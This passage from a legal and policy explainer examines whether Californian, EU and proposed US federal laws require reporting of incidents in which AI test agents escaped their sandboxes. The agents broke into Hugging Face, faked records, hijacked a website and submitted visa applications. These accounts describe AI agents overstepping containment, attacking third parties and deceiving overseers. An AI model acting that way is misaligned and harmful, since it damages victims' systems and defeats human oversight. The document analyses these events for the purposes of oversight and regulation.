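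The breach probably fell short on this last requirement, though a court could disagree. The laws do not define "deceptive techniques" or set a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A developer might use its own previous risk assessment as the baseline, in which case almost any surprise would raise the estimate. A regulator might instead look for a new and credible route to mass harm, which would exclude most incidents.

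The uncertainty also makes the deadline hard to apply. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, and a 15-day deadline counted from then would have fallen on 4 August. But the evidence of faked records became public only in late August. If the deception made the incident reportable, OpenAI could say that it did not discover a critical safety incident until it found that evidence in the transcripts. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to bring out this kind of information, so a developer should not need to have it before the duty to report begins.

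### What California officials decided

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Wijk and colleagues had not yet published their findings about faked records, so he could not have relied on them. The office also told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain which requirement this incident failed to meet.

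The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that also said California's disclosure rules did not cover the breach. Mission Local says the law also did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta, or a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no breakout so far had "clearly" met the threshold, so one could still argue that a particular case did.

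Politicians disagree more about whether SB 53 is good enough than about what it means. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Wiener told KQED that he still considered it strong, though unfinished. He told Mission Local that the bill Newsom vetoed would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI's leaders have since called for a stronger law.

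California has some reason to want more information than its current law provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, says the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. A break-in by hundreds of uninstructed agents is highly useful evidence of this kind, yet California depended on OpenAI to volunteer the details.

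### What authorities can do without a report

A state attorney general can investigate a company that had no duty to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story, says Bonta was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights.

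Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement the company signed with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included commitments on security and a committee to review each model's safety. Depending on its terms, he may be able to act on a broken commitment without showing that a critical safety incident occurred. He can also subpoena documents, which individual members of Congress cannot do. Mission Local reports that members had asked OpenAI for important records with little success.

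SB 53 gives the attorney general two grounds for action that do not require an incident. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about doing so. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against a model going rogue that its framework required. This was only an allegation, but it shows how an outsider might identify a possible violation from a company's published documents.

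The maximum penalty for these violations is also $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The reputational damage from a finding that a company broke its own safety rules may hurt it more than the fine.

Employees can also report to the authorities when their company does not. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority with a reasonable belief that their employer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, a significant omission because outside companies run some of the riskiest tests.

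The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CNA notes that these could include concealing known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC doesn't need to show that anyone broke an AI law, but its authority over deception depends on what a company told people, so a developer that had made few promises about containment would be harder to accuse.

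Criminal charges would be harder still to bring, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had, as Fischer and Presta explain. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a company plainly has that intent. But OpenAI's staff told agents to attack practice programs, and no public evidence suggests that they wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by KQED, argues that a foreign state that did the same thing on purpose would probably have violated the Act and could face indictments or sanctions.

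CNA suggests that the Justice Department could instead use existing fraud, securities and hacking laws to argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system to commit a crime. Recklessness alone may not satisfy a law that requires intentional access. Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a company that knew its agents were attacking somebody and left them running. OpenAI's staff knew in June that agents had misused an internal server, so they knew containment was weak, but this doesn't show they knew that agents were inside Hugging Face.

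A victim could still sue for its losses. The Illinois and New York AI laws create no private right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's, but all three leave other legal duties in place. HSF Kramer, writing mainly about English law, expects civil claims to be conceptually easier than criminal ones because courts can ask familiar questions about whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so caused the loss. In an American negligence case, OpenAI's decision to let the test continue in June could matter a great deal, even if it falls well short of showing criminal intent.

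## What does European law require developers to report?

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU AI Office under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and an incident can qualify without causing dozens of deaths or $1 billion in losses. But the Act doesn't list hacking among the outcomes that make an incident serious, and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers therefore disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

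### The duty in the AI Act

The duty covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), as adopted, presumes that a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

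Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, these providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures. The article also requires them to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft. The authorities must keep what they receive confidential.

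The definition of a serious incident is in European Commission's *Article 3*. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
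- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition refers to AI systems rather than models, but an agent together with its tools should count as a system. The definition also covers harm caused indirectly. If an agent disabled a hospital's records and a patient died because treatment came too late, the incident would probably qualify.

Article 73 of the Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report to national authorities instead of the AI Office.

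### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't set a number of days for "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which is voluntary for providers of these models, sets deadlines for those that sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
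| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough, even without proof. Developers have more time to report a death than the hacking of a company, perhaps because an intruder may still be inside the company's systems or moving on to the next victim.

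The first report must give the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. If the company doesn't know something yet, it can say so. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the systemic risks behind it.

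The final report must also include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. California requires far less, only a short description. The fuller European report would have suited the Hugging Face case, where the most important facts came out weeks later. Companies need to report near misses only as part of a pattern that they can reasonably connect with a serious incident.

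Signatories also have to look for incidents. They must check police and media reports, social media and research papers, and make it easier for users and other outsiders to report problems.

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have ended on 25 July. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI must therefore have contacted them by 21 July. Anthropic had found its three break-ins by 24 July and announced them on 30 July, so it met a five-day deadline only if it told the Commission by 29 July. The officials described briefings, which may not be the same as formal reports.

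### What is binding?

The duty in Article 55 and the definition of a serious incident bind every provider of a model with systemic risk, but the Code's deadlines do not. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by using other appropriate methods, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that hasn't signed the Code must show the Commission that its own method is adequate.

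A signatory that reports on day six breaks its commitment under the Code but does not necessarily violate the Act. It would still have to explain why the delay was not "undue", and the Commission could easily treat five days as the normal standard. Meta, which did not sign the Code, could argue for a longer period, but the Commission would probably compare its delay with the same five days.

The Commission also published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The template's fields follow the Code. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company has less reason to stay silent when unsure whether an event qualifies.

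### Is a break-in serious if nobody is hurt?

A break-in is reportable only if it leads to one of the Act's four outcomes. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It is doubtful that the platform counts as critical infrastructure, and even if it did, the disruption was hardly irreversible, because Hugging Face shut the agents out and kept operating. The two outcomes that could still apply are harm to property and breaches of duties to protect fundamental rights.

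The definition doesn't specify whether property includes data, source code or a working server. If property means only physical things, very few hacks would qualify. If it includes digital assets too, the cost of rebuilding systems and replacing stolen credentials might count, but somebody would still have to decide how large a loss must be to count as serious.

The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so stealing customer records might be reportable as a breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) was written for high-risk systems, but it interprets the same definition. A&O Shearman reads the draft as making a fundamental rights breach reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. Copying a million patients' records might meet that test, but copying five datasets connected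 with hacking benchmarks almost certainly would not.

The best argument for reporting comes from the Code, which sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and mentions cyberattacks by name. This suggests that its drafters thought a cyberattack could be a serious incident. But under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail wherever the two might conflict, so the Code cannot add a fifth harm to the four listed in the Act. A company could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of those four harms.

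Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September 2026, says OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, according to independent researchers, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software packages, in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit anything.

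Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI may have believed that nothing harmful had happened. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and had received no formal report. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. This suggests that it would rather receive too many reports than too few, but it doesn't settle how much harm an incident must cause before the law requires a report.

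Hugging Face can reasonably claim to have suffered serious harm because the agents got so far into its systems, at least if property includes digital assets. That claim is harder to make for the German website, and harder still for RubyGems because even the basic facts are disputed.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied to OpenAI's test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach likely falls outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

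Küsters relies mainly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing or development of AI models from the Act "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, lawmakers wanted to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

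GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack weakens this argument. That model was already publicly available, so a test of it was not "prior" to its release. When the Code deals with systemic risk, it generally treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as the same model, so OpenAI could not easily reply that it was testing a special version with the classifiers switched off. Blaming the damage on the research model, which most of the agents used, would not be a very strong reply either, because the agents shared their discoveries and the definition includes incidents that a system causes indirectly.

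The Act would be much harder to apply to an identical attack by the research model alone. OpenAI never meant to release that model, so on a literal reading all its testing would count as testing before release, and the exemption would never end. It seems strange that a company could avoid the duty by not releasing its most dangerous model.

The Act might still apply, depending on how the company used the model internally. Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company. Training a model and experimenting on it would be exempt, but the Act could apply once staff began using it for ordinary work. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this view some support. It says that a model can count as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system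 and puts that system into service. There is an exception for some purely internal uses, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

This argument would help only if OpenAI's staff were already using the research model for other work, which the published accounts do not establish. The Act also defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so a model used only by engineers in California might not qualify.

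The Act's research exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", so real-world testing is another possible route to applying the Act. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather reliable data about a system's intended purpose. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but the company had meant the test to stay inside a sandbox. The exception therefore fits this case less well than one in which a developer deliberately gives an agent live internet access.

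The Commission may be able to act against the companies without settling any of this. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that theory some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk, so the article applies to them in general.

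The companies could argue that the word "development" only requires them to consider, once a model is on the market, how its training might have made it dangerous, and that the testing itself is still exempt. The Code supports the opposite reading, since its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", but it cannot override the Act. The Commission's theory seems arguable but not certain, and a court may have to decide whether it is correct.

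Küsters considers the gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities come before its release. He wants the Commission to clarify, either in the Code or in separate guidance, how developers should report incidents that occur during these tests.

### From information requests to formal proceedings

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press explains. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins all happened during that year. The companies may therefore argue that the Commission cannot punish what they did in that period, though a failure to file a required report could have continued after the Commission gained these powers.

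Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, while the American state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

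The Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said some providers did not receive them because the Commission had already been in close contact with those providers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

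Such a request is legally binding and must state its purpose and a deadline. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. But the request comes before formal proceedings and does not mean the Commission has accused anyone of breaking the law. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model.

In October, reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's attacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission also asked whether the breaches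 had affected any EU-based organisation.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Some headlines called its requests an investigation, which is fair in the everyday sense, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg also reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though this could change and it might wait until January.

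Politics could also affect the timing. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the cases could increase tensions over those laws.

People other than the developer can also report problems to the Commission. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for engineers, contractors and other insiders. Companies that build products on another provider's model can complain that the provider has broken Article 55. The general complaints tool does not accept complaints about that article, so a hacking victim that doesn't build on the developer's model would have to contact the AI Office some other way.

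### What the victim must report

A hacked company has separate duties under European cybersecurity and data protection law. The same event can trigger several of these duties at once.

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, healthcare and digital infrastructure, including cloud providers. These organisations must report significant incidents, which are those that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. They must send an early warning to their national authority or incident response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is normally due a month after that notification. Each member state puts these rules into its own law, so details vary.

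When a breach affects personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the organisation responsible for the data to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must usually also tell the people affected. A company that only stores data for others must alert those customers without undue delay.

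The GDPR defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person, which is much broader than the lists of data types in most American breach laws. The staff credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face would probably count as personal data if they could be linked to individuals. Whether Hugging Face had to notify anyone would then depend on what somebody could do with the credentials and how quickly the company revoked them.

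The victim's reporting deadlines may pass before the developer knows its model was involved. If NIS2 covered Hugging Face, and the company became aware of a significant incident on 13 July, its early warning would have been due on 14 July and its fuller notification on 16 July. OpenAI's first report under the Code would not have been due until 25 July. The reports would also have gone to different authorities, so the national authority notified first would not have known whose agents were responsible, and the AI Office might not have known the attack had happened.

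## What have the White House and Congress proposed?

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically requires a developer to report that its agent has attacked somebody. The White House has relied on voluntary promises and public warnings. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would require reporting, but one of the best known, the AI Kill Switch Act, would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

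### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a public agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", as MeriTalk (2026) reports. A company that ignores it therefore faces no penalty under the accord itself. However, the FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company might still have legal trouble if it falsely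 told the public it was keeping its promises.

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. Counting from 4 October would make it 1 February. Either way, the recommendations may arrive after the new Congress has started work.

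The Force advises the president and cannot make law. At its first official meeting, it agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including cyberattacks and "model control and accountability". The White House says the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

That same week, the Force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. The warning does not create a legal duty or specify how many hours or days count as a delay. But developers have reason to take it seriously, because the government can put pressure on them without a reporting law. It buys AI services and can open investigations, and earlier in the year its demand that Anthropic cut off foreign users led to a model going offline worldwide.

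Clayton has been blunter about responsibility, saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." This oversimplifies current law, because criminal liability for an attack nobody told the AI to carry out is uncertain and a civil claim would depend on the facts. The remark is a clearer guide to what the administration wants. After learning that Anthropic's agents had submitted visa applications to the State Department, officials told the company to help the affected organisations patch their systems. Clayton cited the case as a reason to consider mandatory reporting.

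Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, will build the reporting system. Stan says it should give the government early warning of problems such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The system would cover some misuse as well as control incidents.

Developers will probably use Michael's system voluntarily or because a government contract requires it, unless Congress makes its use mandatory or an agency finds that an existing law lets it require this. Michael's position at the Pentagon may also make some developers cautious about what they report. He would be asking Anthropic for frank reports, for example, although the company was still in dispute with the Pentagon in October over limits on military use of Claude.

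### What the October practices ask developers to do

The most detailed federal instructions so far are the ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. They are also voluntary. CISA said they were particularly meant for unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased and had reduced safeguards.

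Under the practices, developers should keep time-stamped logs that are hard to alter and complete enough to reconstruct what each agent did and wrote in its reasoning. Agents should have no access to these logs or to the systems that monitor the agents. After an incident, the developer should also preserve the model's parameters, its intermediate versions and the test environment, as far as the investigation needs them. The National Law Review adds that this evidence should include actions the controls blocked, which can show what the agent was trying to do.

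People should verify the key facts, with help from models outside the family that caused the incident. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack would not fully meet this standard, because the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The developer should also check whether similar agents were involved or had escaped their controls in the same way.

CAISSI and the NSA want developers who report voluntarily to focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, rather than just the compromised systems. This amounts to asking for a root-cause analysis, which would be more useful than a list of stolen passwords because it might show whether training had rewarded the behaviour. The agencies want the same kind of information about near misses.

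Under the guidance, developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach its target. In July, that would have included Modal's customer. Developers should share timelines and transcripts with the affected organisations' investigators, which would have saved Hugging Face some work.

Developers should automatically shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. Before restarting, they should rebuild from verified versions, deal with the flaws the agents exploited, and check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown controls work. They should also confirm that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, perhaps by replaying it. Senior leaders must be satisfied with the remaining risk.

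OpenAI's restart of its cyber tests in early July shows why such checks matter and how they can fail. Within a day, agents got back onto the internet through flaws the company had not known about. Replaying the June incident might well not have revealed those flaws. The practices partly allow for this by telling developers to expect agents to find weaknesses frequently, so passing one replay test should not be enough to justify a restart.

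The agencies also ask for a process for recovering from incidents during training that does not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Repairing the server, as OpenAI did, does not address either concern.

Another gap, according to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar, is that the monitoring practice does not cover the accounts and access tokens an agent uses, only the model, its harness, the host computer and the network. The services that accept those tokens keep their own records, which an agent may find harder to falsify. The criticism seems fair after an attack that depended partly on exposed credentials, although better network monitoring might also have caught the attack.

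The practices may gain some legal force indirectly. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable care and to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and evidence requests in lawsuits. If courts agree, a developer that ignored the practices could have more trouble defending against a negligence claim. Developers would also have to reconcile the advice to preserve evidence with privacy rules that limit how much data they keep. NIST plans more guidance, and MeriTalk reports that the agency may revise its log-management guide to cover AI incidents.

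### How the bills compare

The table covers three House bills and the closest Senate counterpart, S. 5601, which applies only to large Pentagon suppliers. A dash means that a detail is not established.

| Bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Treatment of testing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents involving models that Commerce designates | 7 days after discovery | Commerce Department | — | Some dangerous capabilities are reportable in themselves | Introduced 25 June |
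| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Interference with shutdown, concealment from monitors, loss of control, or unintended conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | 15 days after becoming aware | Department of Homeland Security | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Excludes red-teaming and other structured testing | Introduced 23 July; in House Homeland Security Committee |
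| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Safety incidents | — | — | — | — | Introduced; Representative Trahan is revising it |
| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601 | An acute national security risk at a large Pentagon AI supplier | 72 hours | Defense Department | — | — | Introduced 29 September; in Senate Armed Services Committee |

### Would they have covered the Hugging Face attack?

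Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has the best chance of covering the OpenAI incident. The Commerce Department would designate models by what they can do, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. In principle, that could include a research model OpenAI never meant to sell, although Commerce would first have to know the model existed. Reportable incidents include attempts to evade human oversight, which fits agents that broke out of their sandbox and faked some records.

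The bill might have required a report before the break-in. OpenAI's investigators discovered on 4 July that agents had taken over the package server. If that counted as an attempt to evade oversight, a report would have been due by 11 July, the day the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production servers. A report filed that day would have been too late to prevent the theft, but a prompt one might have led somebody to ask whether the tests should continue, provided Commerce had staff ready to read it.

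Moran's bill would also require developers to report certain model abilities, including those that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer could therefore have to report a worrying test result even if the model had stayed in its sandbox. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), Commerce would report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. If Commerce set the reporting thresholds too low, officials would get a report about nearly every new frontier model and might stop reading the reports closely.

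The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu, would give the government more power but cover fewer cases. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to suspend or shut down a model. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. But the draft text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told the public about the attack, so the drafters presumably weren't trying to exempt OpenAI's test.

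The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) may exempt OpenAI's incident anyway, because the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or stressing a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill's definition requires it to take place in "a controlled environment". One could argue that OpenAI's test stopped being red-teaming once the agents reached the internet, because nobody was controlling the environment any more. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must be controlled, so OpenAI could probably rely on that phrase successfully. The visa applications that Clayton uses to argue for mandatory reporting also came from testing, so they might be exempt as well.

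Another problem is that the bill covers an AI system only if the company offers it to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The unreleased research model would meet neither condition. GPT-5.6 Sol, which a minority of the agents used, was already on sale, but a system first sold this year earned nothing last year. Read literally, the rule could exempt every new model from its release until at least the following January, the period when people know least about how it behaves. A court or regulator might avoid this by treating a product and its later versions as one system.

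Homeland Security could correct some of these problems, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology by rule. The bill gives the department no similar power over the definition of a covered incident, so Congress should change that definition itself if it wants reports of attacks that begin in tests.

Without the testing exclusion, the Hugging Face attack would fairly easily qualify as a reportable incident. The bill treats an AI system as out of control if it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by overriding safety restrictions or subverting a monitor. Such an incident would count even if it caused no deaths or $1 billion loss, and without proof that it increased catastrophic risk. For a model already on sale, the bill would therefore require reports of much less destructive incidents than the state laws do.

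Like California's law, the bill gives the developer 15 days to report an incident, keeps non-public information in the report confidential and does not require anyone to warn the victim. A company subject to a shutdown order would have to notify the model's users, but not targets such as Hugging Face in July.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. Requiring immediate compliance is reasonable if a model is attacking a power company, since waiting for a court could make the order useless. But a mistaken order could leave hospitals or businesses without the model for days. The bill asks officials to consider slowing a model or disabling one function before shutting it down completely, and to take account of any disruption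 to critical infrastructure. An order to a developer also can't stop copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

S. 5601, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require some companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts to report spying, theft or sabotage affecting their models. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says the bill applies to contracts worth at least $100 million, and only to companies that spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. These companies would have to report when they bid and recertify the information at least every 90 days.

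This mostly covers attacks on the model, whereas in July the agents were the attackers. The separate 72-hour duty is wider, covering any incident or development that presents an acute national security risk. Hundreds of agents jointly breaking into another company might qualify, but a company could easily dispute that the risk was "acute". The bill would also apply unevenly to developers. OpenAI was among the companies that made agreements with the Pentagon in May, while Anthropic was left out, so OpenAI might have to report an incident that Anthropic would not have to report. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the bill as directed at large AI contractors. The bill would not replace a general reporting law.

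Bills to protect employees who report problems have moved slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025. A broader package that he and Lieu introduced in April also supports whistleblowers. Neither has had a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it on. Whistleblowers might matter most when incidents happen during tests, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of them.

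### A federal floor or a ceiling?

Congress would also have to decide how a federal reporting law affects the state laws in California, New York and Illinois, since it can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. The federal law could set a floor, which would let states require more, or a ceiling, which would prevent them from doing so even if the federal rule proved too weak.

The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced it, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits and disclosure of risks. The word "new" might protect existing state laws, but developers and states could argue for a long time over whether amendments to those laws count as new. An earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years.

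Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November, she published a section-by-section outline that would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor". No bill text had followed by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

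It could be difficult to decide whether a state law is more protective than a federal minimum. Suppose the federal law required a detailed report within seven days, while a state law required a short one within 72 hours. The state's deadline would be stricter, but the federal report would contain more. The federal law would probably have to call for comparing individual requirements rather than whole laws, or companies would end up in court over which law applied.

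The case for a ceiling is that developers sell the same model everywhere and could otherwise face 50 sets of definitions. Lawyers might spend the first day of an incident deciding which forms to file when engineers need answers. But only three states have passed these frontier AI laws so far, and their definitions of a reportable incident are nearly identical, so the burden looks manageable for now, though it could grow.

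If Congress barred stronger state laws and adopted the Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing, no state could close the gap exposed in July. Lieu has said he could accept federal rules replacing state ones once Congress sets a "reasonable standard", but that he would reject a bill treating federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting another bill that would set federal minimum standards for testing, audits and disclosure.

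### What developers and their critics want

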